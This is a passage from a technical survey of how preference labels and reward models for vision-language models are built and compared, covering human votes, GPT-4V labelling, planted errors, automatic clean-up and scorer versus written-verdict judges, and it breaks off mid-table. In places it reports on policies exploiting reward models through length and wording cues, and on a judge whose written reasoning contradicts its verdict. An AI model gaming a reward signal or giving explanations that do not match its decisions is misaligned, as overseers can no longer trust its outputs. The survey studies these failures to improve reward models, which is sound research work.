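Here γ is a style coefficient, unrelated to the weight in RLHF-V. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.27 overall. It was 0.46 for requests to describe an image and 0.19 for homework. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage on the normalised length scale would raise the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 61% for descriptions, but only to 55% for homework. Users also favoured answers that named more specific people, places and things, especially when they asked what something was.

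Chou and colleagues suspect that style matters so much in descriptions because most models identify the main subject correctly, which leaves users with little else to choose on. This fits with how often users voted that both answers were bad, which was in 11% of comparisons for descriptions and 31% for homework. The votes could also mean that users don't check long descriptions closely. A false detail in the fourth sentence of a description can be easier to miss than a wrong final answer to a homework problem.

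The length coefficient doesn't prove that users chose badly, since a longer description may contain more correct details. The coefficient doesn't separate useful detail from padding. That distinction matters a great deal for a reward model, because every extra sentence is another chance to hallucinate. Chou and colleagues say that the votes are meant to measure preference and aren't an explicit test of factual accuracy.

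### Ties and contradictory votes

In VisionArena, agreement between users and experts drops from 72% to 56% when ties are counted, and agreement among experts drops from 77% to 59%. Some of the drop is expected, since people are less likely to agree when they have more options. But it also means that annotators often disagree about whether two responses differ meaningfully.

How a project handles ties affects what its final labels mean. Yasunaga and colleagues dropped comparisons where the majority saw no difference or where three annotators gave three different verdicts. Their benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cases people found hardest.

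Zhang and colleagues turned ties into usable pairs. When several answers were equally poor, annotators wrote a correct one, and when several were equally good, they put deliberate errors into one. The resulting label is clear, but it no longer records a choice between two answers that models gave. It also brings back the problem, described in the density-ratio analysis, of comparing text from different sources, because a reward model could learn to recognise text that a person wrote.

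Votes can also contradict each other across pairs. If people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences, because a reward model's scores put the answers in a single order. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, found many such cycles in a dataset of questions about videos. 1,116 crowdworkers made about 94,000 comparisons between 19 models' answers to 497 questions, with ties allowed. Combining the votes gave a graph of 57,998 preferences between answers. A program then removed 22% of these preferences to eliminate the cycles, leaving 45,036.

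The 22% of votes may include sound judgements that the program removed to break a cycle. People can also produce cycles without any mistakes if some care most about accuracy and others about detail. These cases are hard to tell apart because most pairs would have had only one or two judges. Nineteen answers to a question form 171 pairs, so 94,000 votes come to little more than one per pair.

For a smaller set of 240 prompts with images, Yang and colleagues had people rank eight answers from best to worst. A full ranking puts every answer in one order, so it can't contain a cycle and can look more consistent than pairwise votes even if the annotators were no more certain.

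### Who looked, and how closely

A preference label records which answer someone chose, but not whether that person enlarged the image, read the small print or counted the chairs. High agreement between annotators doesn't show that they checked, because two people who both overlook a wrong number on a chart will agree with each other. A reward model trained on their labels will learn to ignore the number.

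Labellers may also lack expertise in the subject of a question. MM-RLHF includes questions about medical images and mathematics, but the experts who checked its labels specialised in multimodal research. Chou and colleagues infer from the conversations that most of their users probably work in science and technology and live in North America, Europe or East Asia. They say the data underrepresent medicine and help for people with impaired vision, two areas where a false statement about an image could do serious harm.

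Yasunaga and colleagues recruited specialists in mathematics and in each of 30 college subjects to check worked solutions that had reached the correct final answer. The project discarded about 40% of the samples because the specialists found flaws in the reasoning. An annotator who checked only the final answers would have accepted all of these samples.

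## Machine-made labels: AI feedback, planted errors and automatic clean-up

Labeling a long answer takes a person more than eight minutes, so people can label tens of thousands of image questions but hardly millions. Developers who want more preference pairs can have a strong model rank the answers. They can also write a deliberately wrong answer, so they already know which answer in the pair is worse, or use reward models to clean up existing labels.

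### A stronger model ranks the answers

*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) was the first large dataset of this kind. It contains 82,400 instructions covering 67,000 images, and at least four models from a pool of twelve answered each instruction. GPT-4V was given the image, the instruction and four answers in a single prompt, and rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations. In each pair of answers, the researchers labelled the one with the higher average rating as chosen. They dropped ties, which left 399,400 pairs.

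The labels cost about $0.004 per instruction, or roughly $330 for the whole dataset. Li, Xie and colleagues say the human labels that Sun and colleagues collected cost $0.50 each.

Human annotators compared the answers in 200 of the pairs to check the labels. They agreed with GPT-4V 76% of the time, and with one another just as often. This doesn't mean that GPT-4V and people make the same mistakes. In one pair, the question was whether there was an analogue clock with a white frame on the wall. One answer said yes, on the right, and the other said no. All the human annotators found the clock, but GPT-4V missed it and gave the true answer 1 for faithfulness and the false one 5. Both answers had full marks on the other two criteria, so this misreading decided the label, and DPO on the pair would train a model to say there is no clock.

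GPT-4V was also one of the twelve models that wrote answers. It gave its own answers an average score of 4.70, while the runner-up got 3.95. Its answers probably were better than those of the open models of 2023, but Li, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour its own style and long, detailed answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links judges' neglect of the image to a preference for the more informative answer. This preference is dangerous for image descriptions because invented details also look informative.

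The ratings carried more information than an answer's length or which model wrote it. The open model Qwen-VL-Chat initially scored 1439 on MME, a test of perception. Training it on pairs in which the longest answer always won lowered its score to 1334. When GPT-4V's answer always won, the score fell to 1210, partly because the model started giving detailed answers where the test required a yes or no. Training on the actual ratings raised the score to 1540.

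A judge's verdict can also depend on which answer comes first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four text judges 1,200 pairs in both orders. When forced to choose, the most consistent judge reversed its verdict in 24% of pairs by picking the same position both times, and the least consistent did so in 53%. Judges with vision have the same problem. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model choosing among a few images picked the first in 44.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% for an even spread. It changed its choice on 54.0% of prompts when the order changed.

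If the answers appear in random order, a pair whose verdict depends on that order gets an effectively random label. The usual remedy, which *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed for text, is to ask twice with the answers swapped and accept a win only if both verdicts agree. This doubles the number of judgments for pairs. It is less practical for four answers in one prompt, which can come in 24 orders.

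### Checking one claim at a time

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, gave the labelling model an easier job. Their procedure goes as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt with the same settings, so that they differ in content more than in style.
2. A language model splits each answer into single factual claims and leaves out opinions.
3. Each claim becomes a yes-or-no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" turns into "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
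4. A vision-language model answers each question, and the answer's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" was more probable than "yes".
5. The higher-scoring answer in a pair becomes the chosen one. The researchers keep at most two pairs per prompt and drop some pairs so that chosen and rejected answers differ in average length by less than a word.

The policy trains on these pairs by DPO and then writes new answers for the next round. There were four rounds of 4,000 prompts.

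After training on labels from the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, the much smaller LLaVA 1.5 hallucinated objects in 10.5% of its descriptions, down from 54.5%. This is the paper's headline 80.7% reduction, and it put the model below its labeller's own rate of 12.6%. The improvement was smaller when people checked for hallucinations of every kind, with the share of answers containing one falling from 67.1% to 44.5%.

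Splitting the answers into claims accounted for most of the improvement. When the same labeller gave each answer one overall score instead, human evaluators accepted 66.7% of the resulting pairs, compared with 96.7% with split answers. Training on the overall scores left object hallucination almost unchanged at 53.1%, while training on split claims in the same experiment reduced it to 20.6%.

These acceptance rates are generous because evaluators accepted a label whenever the chosen answer was at least as good as the rejected one, so ties counted in the label's favour. VLFeedback reached 92.3% by this measure, though the VLFeedback paper had reported 76% agreement.

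The labeller doesn't have to be stronger than the policy. Yu, Zhang and colleagues also had a 12-billion-parameter model, OmniLMM, check its own answers, and its object hallucination rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. This probably works because answering a direct question about one object is easier than describing an image freely, and because a model doesn't invent the same object every time. If it invents the same object in every sample and confirms it when asked, no preference pair will expose the mistake.

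Counting rejected claims favours answers that say less. Suppose one answer makes twelve claims, two of them false, and another makes four, one of them false. The second wins, although a larger share of it is wrong and it leaves out much more. The length filter limits this bias but can't remove it, since a long sentence may contain few claims. The count also gives a wrong shade of blue the same weight as an invented pedestrian. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, address this by giving severe hallucinations more weight in training. They train a detector on a small set of AI-labelled sentences and build pairs by rewriting the sentences it flags.

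One result from RLAIF-V casts doubt on the idea that human labels are the gold standard. Replacing the chosen answers with human-written ones from RLHF-V made those answers more accurate but the trained model worse. Its object hallucination rate was 25.7%, compared with 10.1% when both answers came from the policy. The researchers suspect that the human text introduced shallow patterns, as the density-ratio analysis would predict.

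### Planting errors in a correct answer

Writing a subtle visual mistake is easier for a model than finding one. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) used this in POVID, a method described in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. They took 17,000 answers from an existing training set, treated them as correct, and had GPT-4V write a false version of each. For captions, GPT-4V could add an object that often appears in such scenes, change how objects relate to each other, or alter a number or a colour. One original caption describes two men in a small boat, one of them watching a television. In the false version, the men have fishing poles and both are watching the television.

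The label in such a pair comes from how the pair was made, so nobody has to judge which answer is better. But the label is only as good as the original answer. These original answers came from the LLaVA data, which, as Li, Xie and colleagues note, language models wrote from text descriptions of the images.

POVID's other source of wrong answers is the policy. During training, a program adds enough noise to the image to obscure details while leaving the scene recognizable to a person. At each position in the correct answer, the program takes the word that the policy rates most likely given the noisy image and the correct words so far. If the photograph shows a knife and a plate, the policy may continue "there are a knife and" with "fork", which usually goes with a knife. With too much noise, it starts predicting "pixel". Training pushes the policy away from these guesses.

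Before training, 66.8% of LLaVA 1.5's captions contained a hallucinated object. That share fell to 39.6% after training with GPT-4V's planted errors alone, 50.4% with the noisy images alone, and 31.8% with both.

A reward model trained on planted errors can learn to detect traces of how the errors were inserted. Li, Wen and colleagues found that a reward model trained and tested without images picked the original answer in 99.5% of POVID's pairs. GPT-4V has to write something about an absent object to insert it into a text, and the false versions often contain descriptions irrelevant to the question. The original answer was longer in only 31.5% of pairs, but length isn't the only clue, because text-only accuracy stayed high after the researchers balanced the lengths. A reward model that learns to penalise irrelevant description can score almost perfectly on this dataset and still transfer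 badly to others.

The noisy-image step could introduce a different bias. The wrong words it produces are those the policy expects from the surrounding text, so a scorer could learn to prefer "plate" to "fork" only because "plate" is less predictable.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, use smaller edits. A model changes a colour, count or position in an answer and keeps the rest, including the reasoning. A program then compares each edited answer with a reference answer and discards those in which the intended fact didn't change. This should remove the tell-tale extra description, but the edits can still favour common colours or numbers.

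### Cleaning up labels with reward models

Existing datasets contain mistakes from all these methods, and newer work tries to remove them automatically. In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Chris and colleagues (2025) first deleted duplicates and pairs whose preference GPT-4o judged ambiguous. They trained a temporary reward model on the remaining 200,000 or so pairs and used it to score all the data. Where the chosen answer scored low, or barely above the rejected one, GPT-4o wrote a new chosen answer. They kept 150,000 pairs after this step. The replacements may be better answers, but they also make GPT-4o's style more common among the chosen answers.

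The reward model's own uncertainty is a signal that is easier to obtain. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy-Guided Data-Efficient Training for Multimodal Reasoning Reward Models* that high entropy in a reward model's response, meaning that it spreads its probability over many possible words, tends to go with wrong verdicts. They use entropy to filter out unreliable pairs, but a confident misreading has low entropy and would pass the filter.

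The most elaborate clean-up so far is by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*. They first build their own pairs, from prompts that come with a reference answer:

1. For each prompt, a program picks one of six models at random, and that model writes all the candidate answers. Style then says little about which answer is better.
2. GPT-5.2 scores the candidates together. It has the reference answer, but first writes its own. It then weights six criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and gives each answer a score from 0 to 10 on each.
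3. If every candidate is poor, a randomly selected proprietary model writes a better answer with the help of the reference. If every candidate is good, the program adds noise to the image and the original model answers again, which produces a worse answer in the same style.
4. GPT-5.2 scores each answer again on its own, where there is no order to influence it. A pair survives only if both rounds of scoring put the same answer ahead.

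This produced 337,000 pairs. The last step removed 68,000 pairs and still raised the accuracy of the resulting reward model from 76.9% to 78.7%.

Another 133,000 pairs come from human preferences about generated images. People originally saw two images made from one text prompt and chose the better one. The conversion puts both images into the question and uses "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and its reverse as the two answers. Because a program shuffles the images, each statement is right about half the time, and a scorer that ignores the images can't beat chance. With 50,000 such pairs, a reward model reached 63.1%. With an earlier conversion, which scored the text prompt as if it were an answer about each image, the figure was 53.0%.

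Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained a first reward model on these 470,000 pairs and then used it to clean five public datasets, including VLFeedback, RLAIF-V, POVID and MM-RLHF. Several reward models first voted on each pair, and the researchers flipped the labels of the half of the outvoted pairs with the strongest opposition. They then kept every pair whose label matched the newly trained reward model's preference. Several vision-language models relabelled the rest, each judging the pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs with tied votes. They retrained the reward model on the enlarged data, used it to check everything again, and repeated the process with the next datasets. After two rounds they had 929,000 pairs.

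The final reward model scored 80.5% across three benchmarks, compared with 75.2% for BaseReward, which had 2.8 million training samples. That average weights every test item equally, and 4,711 of the 6,128 items come from the benchmark where BaseReward is weakest. Weighting the benchmarks equally narrows the gap to 84.1% against 82.2%. The new model also starts from a newer base model. A version built on Qwen2.5-VL, as BaseReward was, scores about 79.1% over all items, so most of the lead on that average remains.

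Adding the public datasets uncleaned to the researchers' own 470,000 pairs lowered the score from 79.4% to 75.5%, while adding them after cleaning raised it to 80.5%. The gain of 1.1 points is small for twice as much data, so the clean-up mostly kept the public data from lowering the score.

Letting reward models decide which labels are wrong is risky. In the earlier toy case, a reward model that relies on the wording cue will disagree with the label in the 15% of pairs where the cue fails. If the clean-up deletes those pairs or flips their labels, the cue will match the label in every pair, and training will do little to make the model use the image. Sending disputed pairs to other models gives some protection, provided those models use the image and don't favour the same wording.

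### Human and machine labels compared

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also trained reward models on uncleaned versions of several public datasets and on equally large samples of their own single-image pairs. They measured accuracy on the same three benchmarks.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Pairs | Accuracy | Accuracy with the new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | People | 50,000 | 71.2% | 77.5% |
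| RLAIF-V | Open model, claim by claim | 83,000 | 73.2% | 78.5% |
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V, whole answers | 317,000 | 72.7% | 78.9% |

The human labels come last in the table, but this is weak evidence against human judgement. The reward model trained on them scored 94.7% on the benchmark from the same project but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that a fixed set of models wrote MM-RLHF's answers and that the chosen ones often came from the stronger models, so even with careful labels, a reward model could learn to recognise which model wrote an answer. The table also gives little evidence that more data helps by itself, since VLFeedback has almost four times as many pairs as RLAIF-V and does no better.

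People seem to be better than AI models at finding false details. Li, Xie and colleagues compared 1,400 of their GPT-4V-labelled pairs with RLHF-V's 1,400 human corrections. The corrections reduced hallucination but hurt the model on broader tests, while the GPT-4V labels improved perception and general ability but left hallucination about the same. Zhou and colleagues also found that training LLaVA 1.5 on VLFeedback lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 66.8% to 56.3%, while the much smaller RLHF-V lowered it to 44.6%. The team's own planted errors did better than either dataset, at almost no labelling cost, though those errors specifically target absent objects, which is what this measure counts.

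One model's mistakes are also harder to average out than those of several people. If three people each have a 75% chance of giving the right label, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. A model that misses white clock frames against white walls will probably miss them every time, so asking it three times helps much less, and using it to label a larger dataset repeats the mistake. People share some blind spots too, but fifty annotators are less likely to all miss the same thing.

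### Labelling images that the judge cannot read

A judge that can't read an image can still label answers correctly if it gets the relevant fact from another source, such as a reference answer. Suppose a chart shows sales of 47, and two answers give 47 and 74. If the judge has a reference answer of 47, it only has to compare numbers in text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that without a reference answer, a judge that can't answer the question can't reliably grade the answers.

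A judge that can read the image may still choose the wrong answer. Park and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers that differed only in a planted visual error, and separately asked them about the fact in question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B preferred the wrong answer in 30.5% of pairs. In 14.0% of pairs it also got the direct question wrong, while in 16.4% it answered the question correctly but still chose the answer that contradicted its reply. Some of those correct replies may have been lucky guesses, but a sharper image encoder alone would probably leave about half of these errors unfixed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* describes the same failure in text, where judges misgraded basic mathematics problems they could solve. Its remedy was to have the judge solve the problem first, then show it that solution while it graded.

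Reference answers help most with short factual questions. The reference "a kitchen with three chairs" can settle a dispute about the chairs but not one about a microwave, which the writer may have left out. References can also be wrong. The GPT-5.2 prompt in DT2IT-MRM includes a warning about this and an instruction to examine the image carefully, which helps only if the model can see the relevant detail.

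Verifiers don't depend on how well a judge perceives the image, but they check even less of a response. An answer key counts a lucky guess as correct, and object labels don't record what the objects are doing. When someone uploads a photograph of their own kitchen and asks for a description, there is normally no answer key, label or reference, so the judge has to rely on what it perceives in the image.

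## Training comparisons: models that give a score and models that write a verdict

A vision-language reward model can express its preference as a score or as a written verdict. Papers that compare the two kinds, trained on the same data, differ on which is more accurate. The difference seems to come largely from how well each team trained the simpler, score-only model. The choice of data and base model often matters more than the choice between a score and a verdict.

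Most of these papers use VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled answer pairs covering general questions, hallucination and reasoning. The scores below are its macro scores, which give the three categories equal weight.

### Replacing the output layer with a score

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it reads. Its output layer normally converts the latest hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To build a discriminative reward model, developers swap that layer for a reward head, which converts the hidden state h into a single score:

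r = w · h + b

Training with the Bradley-Terry loss sets the weights w and the constant b, and usually adjusts the language model too. *Learning What Matters* reports that Skywork-VL Reward's head adds only about 3,600 weights to a model with 7 billion parameters.

In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) built their reward model, IXC-2.5-Reward, from a 7-billion-parameter model that could already answer questions about images. They averaged the hidden states of all tokens and applied a score head to the result. They trained the head and the language model but froze the image encoder and the projector, as many later teams did. Freezing saves work, because the encoder's output already suits the language model, but it prevents preference training from improving what the encoder extracts. If the encoder loses the position of a distant clock's hands, the language model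 has to judge answers about the time without it.

IXC-2.5-Reward scored 70.0% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 62.4% for GPT-4o as a judge. The lead came entirely from the general questions, where IXC-2.5-Reward scored 84.7% and GPT-4o 49.1%. GPT-4o was better on hallucination (67.6% versus 62.5%) and on reasoning. Zang and colleagues explain that judges that write a verdict often declared ties on the general questions, whereas two numerical scores are almost never equal. Some of IXC-2.5-Reward's advantage therefore comes from always choosing one of the two answers.

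The team then trained a policy against the reward model with PPO. The policy's score on WildVision, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, rose from 37.5 to 74.6, while its accuracy on MathVista, which has fixed answers, went from 63.7% to 63.4%. Chat benchmarks can exaggerate such gains. The researchers had removed training pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one, and the policy's results improved when they left those pairs in. They attribute this to AI judges overrating long answers.

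### What changes a scorer's accuracy

*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varied the components of a scorer one at a time. The reward head experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about 200,000 preference pairs. SiLU in the table is the activation function SiLU(z) = z × σ(z), which lets a head with several layers compute more than a weighted sum.

| Reward head | VL-RewardBench | Hallucination pairs only |
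|---|---|---|
| One layer | 70.3% | 67.4% |
| Two layers, no activation | 71.0% | 68.8% |
| Two layers, SiLU | 75.6% | 79.7% |
| Three layers, SiLU | 70.8% | 67.2% |
| Four layers, SiLU | 68.6% | 63.4% |
| Five layers, SiLU | 72.7% | 73.2% |

The two-layer SiLU head scored highest. Oddly, adding a third layer lowered the hallucination score by 12 points, and using five layers recovered half of that loss. Variation between training runs probably explains part of this pattern. Yang and colleagues tested heads on another base model, Molmo2-4B, and also found SiLU best, but it beat a single layer by only 0.8 points across six benchmarks.

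Two common ways of restraining the scores didn't help. A penalty that pulls them towards zero lowered accuracy, and dividing each score by the logarithm of the answer's length brought no improvement.

The base model made a larger difference. Replacing Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the similarly sized InternVL3-8B lowered the average across three image benchmarks from 80.2% to 72.1%, but raised the average on text benchmarks from 63.0% to 76.8%. An eight-point gap between two reward models on images can therefore come from their base models alone. Model size mattered less, with an increase from 3 to 32 billion parameters within the Qwen2.5-VL family adding only 3.2 points on images.

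In another experiment, the researchers averaged the scores of a Qwen and an InternVL reward model. Together, the models scored 82.6% on the image benchmarks, compared with 81.0% and 78.1% separately. Weighting the models by their accuracy on held-out data worked less well than a plain average.

The final BaseReward model, with the two-layer head and far more training pairs, scored 80.9% on VL-RewardBench.

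### Scoring all the answers in one pass

An ordinary scorer processes the image again for every answer. The model in *You Only Judge Once* (April 2026) instead reads the image, the question and all N answers as one sequence, with a separator between answers. The head takes the hidden state at the last token of each answer and produces N scores, and training minimises

loss = −log[ e^(score of the best answer) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all answers ]

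If the best answer scores 1.2 and the other three score 0.4, 0.4 and 0, the model gives the best answer a 45% probability, and the loss is 0.79. With two answers, the formula is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss.

With four answers, this cut the time per question by a factor of 3.9 for video and about 2 for images. The speedup is larger for video because visual tokens make up most of the sequence. The model can also compare each answer directly with earlier ones, but not later ones, because its hidden state depends only on what came before. The researchers shuffled the answers during training to discourage the model from favoring any position.

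The joint scorer based on Molmo2-4B scored 82.2% on VL-RewardBench when trained on 436,000 samples, but only 62.1% when trained on 73,000. To isolate the effect of joint scoring, Yang and colleagues trained joint and separate scorers on the same 73,000 samples. With Molmo2-4B, joint scoring raised the average over six benchmarks from 54.0% to 64.8%. With Qwen3-VL-4B, it raised the average only from 63.0% to 65.1%, and separate scoring was better on all three image benchmarks that use pairs (67.4% versus 63.6% on VL-RewardBench). Joint scoring is reliably faster, but its accuracy gain depends on the base model.

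### Choosing which criteria count

A single score doesn't show whether an answer lost points for a wrong colour or a rude tone. VL-MDR, the reward model from *Learning What Matters*, scores each answer on 21 criteria, such as object counting, object location and privacy. It first uses the image and question to pick the three criteria that seem most relevant. A second head gives each of the three a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the reward is the weighted sum of the answer's scores on them.

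Suppose someone asks how many chairs are in a kitchen, and the reward model gives weights of 0.6 to counting, 0.3 to location and 0.1 to the general scene. An answer with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 gets a reward of 0.80. An answer with the wrong count and scores of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8 gets 0.50. The separate scores show that counting is the problem, but not which chair the answer left out.

In an ablation with 200,000 pairs, a model with one overall score got 60.9% on VL-RewardBench. An otherwise similar model with 21 heads, but no labels for the separate criteria, got 65.9%. Adding those labels raised the result to 68.5%, and selecting three criteria per question raised it to 70.0%. Three large vision-language models produced the labels, and the researchers kept only pairs on which all three agreed with the original preference. This filter can miss visual mistakes that all three models share.

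A reward model that selects its criteria from the question can miss hallucinations. If someone asks about the chairs in an image and the answer also mentions a microwave that isn't there, the error may fall under a criterion the model didn't select.

### Judges that write before they decide

The simplest generative reward model reads both answers and writes "1" or "2". Training raises the probability of the token that matches the label. Zhang, Yang and colleagues copied this design from Seed-1.5-VL, a ByteDance model. Their copy scored 53.1% on VL-RewardBench without training, little better than guessing, and 73.1% after training on the 200,000 pairs.

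MM-RLHF's reward model writes a critique of an answer, and a reward head then scores the critique. The model learned from the reasons MM-RLHF's annotators gave. It scored about 82% on MM-RLHF's own benchmark but 51.0% on VL-RewardBench. The same design reached 62.8% when Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained it on critiques by GPT-4o. If an answer mentions a microwave that isn't in the image and the critique misses the error, the head is unlikely to lower the score.

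LLaVA-Critic, which writes critiques and states its judgement in text, scored 44.0%, worse than guessing. UnifiedReward judges generated images as well as answers about images, and its successor, UnifiedReward-Think, reasons at length before deciding. In *Learning What Matters*, accuracy on hallucination pairs rose from 58.6% with UnifiedReward to 72.5% with UnifiedReward-Think, but barely changed in the other two categories. Having to go through an answer in writing may help a judge find more false details, though the training of the two models may differ in other ways.

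### Training a judge to reason

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, trained a judge to reason with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o first wrote example analyses for 200,000 pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then used only the harder pairs, where GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts to match the label or had failed three times. The judge's own reward was

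reward = correct × (1 + 0.5 × consistent) + 0.5 × well formatted

Each term is 1 or 0. A correct, consistent and well-formatted verdict earns 2.0, a correct verdict that contradicts its own reasoning earns 1.5, and a wrong one earns at most 0.5.

The researchers added the consistency term because, during training, the judge would argue that the second answer was better and then write "1". If the label was 1, a reward for correctness alone reinforced the contradiction. They used another vision-language model to check that the reasoning and the verdict agreed. This makes the explanation more useful to a reader, but a judge can still misread a chart and argue consistently from the wrong number.

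One of two numerical problems that made training unstable was very large probability ratios. PPO-style algorithms multiply each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If a token's log-probability rises from −10 to −0.1, that ratio is about 19,930. When the advantage is −1, the usual clipping doesn't reduce the ratio's effect on the loss. The researchers therefore limited the ratio to between 0.001 and 1,000 before applying the usual clipping.

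The other problem arises when nearly every verdict in a batch is correct. If 255 verdicts earn 1 and one earns 0, normalisation gives the single mistake an advantage of about −16. R1-Reward keeps training stable by setting any advantage beyond ±3 to zero. But with rewards of only 1 and 0, a mistake's advantage is −√(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct verdicts, and this falls below −3 once p exceeds 90%. Above that share, the judge learns nothing directly from its mistakes, which may include those on pairs where the wording points to the wrong answer. R1-Reward's actual reward has more levels and its pairs are hard, so batches may not often reach this point.

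Training collapsed without these changes, but with them R1-Reward scored 71.4% on VL-RewardBench, up from 64.1% after imitation alone. A majority vote over 15 attempts raised this to 76.4%. The paper also sees untapped potential in the fact that at least one of 15 attempts was correct for nearly every pair, but random guessing between two verdicts would achieve this for 99.997% of pairs.

### Different winners on the same data

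Four comparisons hold the base model and the preference data fixed.

| Paper and base model | Score only | Written verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *BaseReward*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.6% | 73.1% (one token), 71.4% (R1-Reward) |
| *R1-Reward*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.8% | 71.4% |
| *MSRL*, InternVL3.5-4B | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| *MSRL*, InternVL3.5-8B | 64.3% | 66.6% |

The first two rows can't both be a fair test of the designs. The two papers have the same lead author and both trained a scorer with a two-layer head on the same 200,000 pairs, but one scorer got 75.6% and the other 53.8%. Training settings such as the learning rate, or the activation function in the head, may explain the gap. *R1-Reward*'s conclusion that reasoning needs much less data than scoring depends on a comparison with a weak scorer. The comparisons in *MSRL* are closer, and which design wins depends on the size of the model.

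Reasoning has a clearer advantage on Multimodal RewardBench, where R1-Reward got 82.2% and the scorer trained on the same pairs got 64.5%. Most of the gap comes from safety (99.6% versus 42.9%) and coding (79.6% versus 49.3%). On short questions about images, the two were almost level, at 86.5% and 84.3%. Training the scorer on BaseReward's larger dataset raised its safety result to 81.5%, so data accounted for much of the safety gap. Coding stayed at about 50%, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out that the dataset had no coding preferences.

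Comparisons between published models are even weaker evidence, because IXC-2.5-Reward, R1-Reward and the one-pass Molmo2 scorer differ in base model, data and design.

### Cost, explanations and ease of exploitation

Scorers take much less compute to run. *Learning What Matters* reports that, on the same graphics card, Skywork-VL Reward needed 0.216 GPU-hours to judge all of VL-RewardBench, compared with 0.423 for LLaVA-Critic and 0.518 for UnifiedReward-Think. The gap grows in reinforcement learning. A scorer makes eight passes to score eight answers to a question, but when Zhang, Yang and colleagues used R1-Reward in GRPO, they had it judge all 56 ordered pairs. If each verdict took as much compute as one from UnifiedReward-Think, judging those pairs would take over thirty times as much compute as using the scorer.

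R1-Reward's contradictions are a reason not to assume that a judge's written explanation caused its verdict. VL-MDR's criteria tell the reader more than a bare score but less than a written explanation, and the model uses about as much compute as an ordinary scorer.

It is less clear whether scorers or judges are easier for a policy to exploit. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found R1-Reward highly sensitive to the order of the answers and the wording of the prompt. Order can't affect a scorer that sees one answer at a time, but such a scorer can still reward a wording cue, as in the toy case. None of these comparisons runs a fair test, which would optimise policies hard against a scorer and a judge of equal accuracy and check the results against the images.

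The training runs do give a hint about what both kinds reward. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against four rewards:

| Reward | WildVision (chat) | MathVista (fixed answers) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.4 | 61.8% |
| R1-Reward | 51.4 | 61.2% |
| BaseReward | 54.0 | 60.9% |
| Exact match with a known answer | 46.4 | 63.1% |
| Exact match, otherwise BaseReward | 54.0 | 64.3% |

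Both learned rewards improved chat and made mathematics slightly worse, though the drop in mathematics is small and could be noise. The combined reward gives 1 for an exact match and otherwise converts BaseReward's score to a number between 0 and 1. A wrong answer therefore can't score higher than a matching one, however good its style, but this protection works only where there is an answer key.

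Joint scoring also helped in reinforcement learning. When Yang and colleagues trained policies with GRPO, the joint scorer raised the WildVision score by 5.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the separate scorer, whose reward was unstable during training. GRPO relies on score differences within a group of answers, which a joint scorer learns to produce. This may explain the larger gain, but the separate scorer was also far less accurate in the controlled test on this base model.

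### What text-only preferences teach an image judge

Text preference data is plentiful. UltraFeedback, an AI-labelled collection, has over 340,000 pairs, and the dataset used for MSRL has about a million. If an image judge could learn most of what it needs from this data, developers would need far fewer of the expensive labels that require someone to look at an image.

In *RoVRM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) trained a scorer based on LLaVA-1.5-7B first on text preferences, then on image preferences with a caption in place of each image, and finally on image preferences with the images themselves. The caption stage trains the model to judge answers about a scene before it has to process the scene from pixels. For the first two stages, they selected preference pairs whose effect on the model's weights resembled that of the next stage's data, and 20,000 selected text pairs worked better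 than 40,000.

In one test, the scorer picked the best of eight answers. On the AMBER benchmark, 37.1% of ordinary answers contained a hallucination. A scorer trained only on images lowered this to 29.0%, and the full three-stage scorer lowered it to 23.9%. Without the text stage, the figure was 26.7%, so text preferences accounted for about three points. They mattered more for general helpfulness, where the score on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, was 82.0 with the text stage and 71.3 without it. In reinforcement learning, removing the text stage raised hallucination much more, from 23.4% to 35.0%. This result is hard to interpret because a scorer trained only on images did better, at 29.1%.

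After training on text preferences, 5,000 image pairs gave results comparable to 83,000 without that training. Training on text preferences alone gave worse results, particularly in reinforcement learning.

*BaseReward* has the most direct comparison. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained separate scorers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each on a single dataset. The hallucination results come from VL-RewardBench, and the other results come from Multimodal RewardBench.

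| Training pairs | Hallucination | Short questions about images | Safety |
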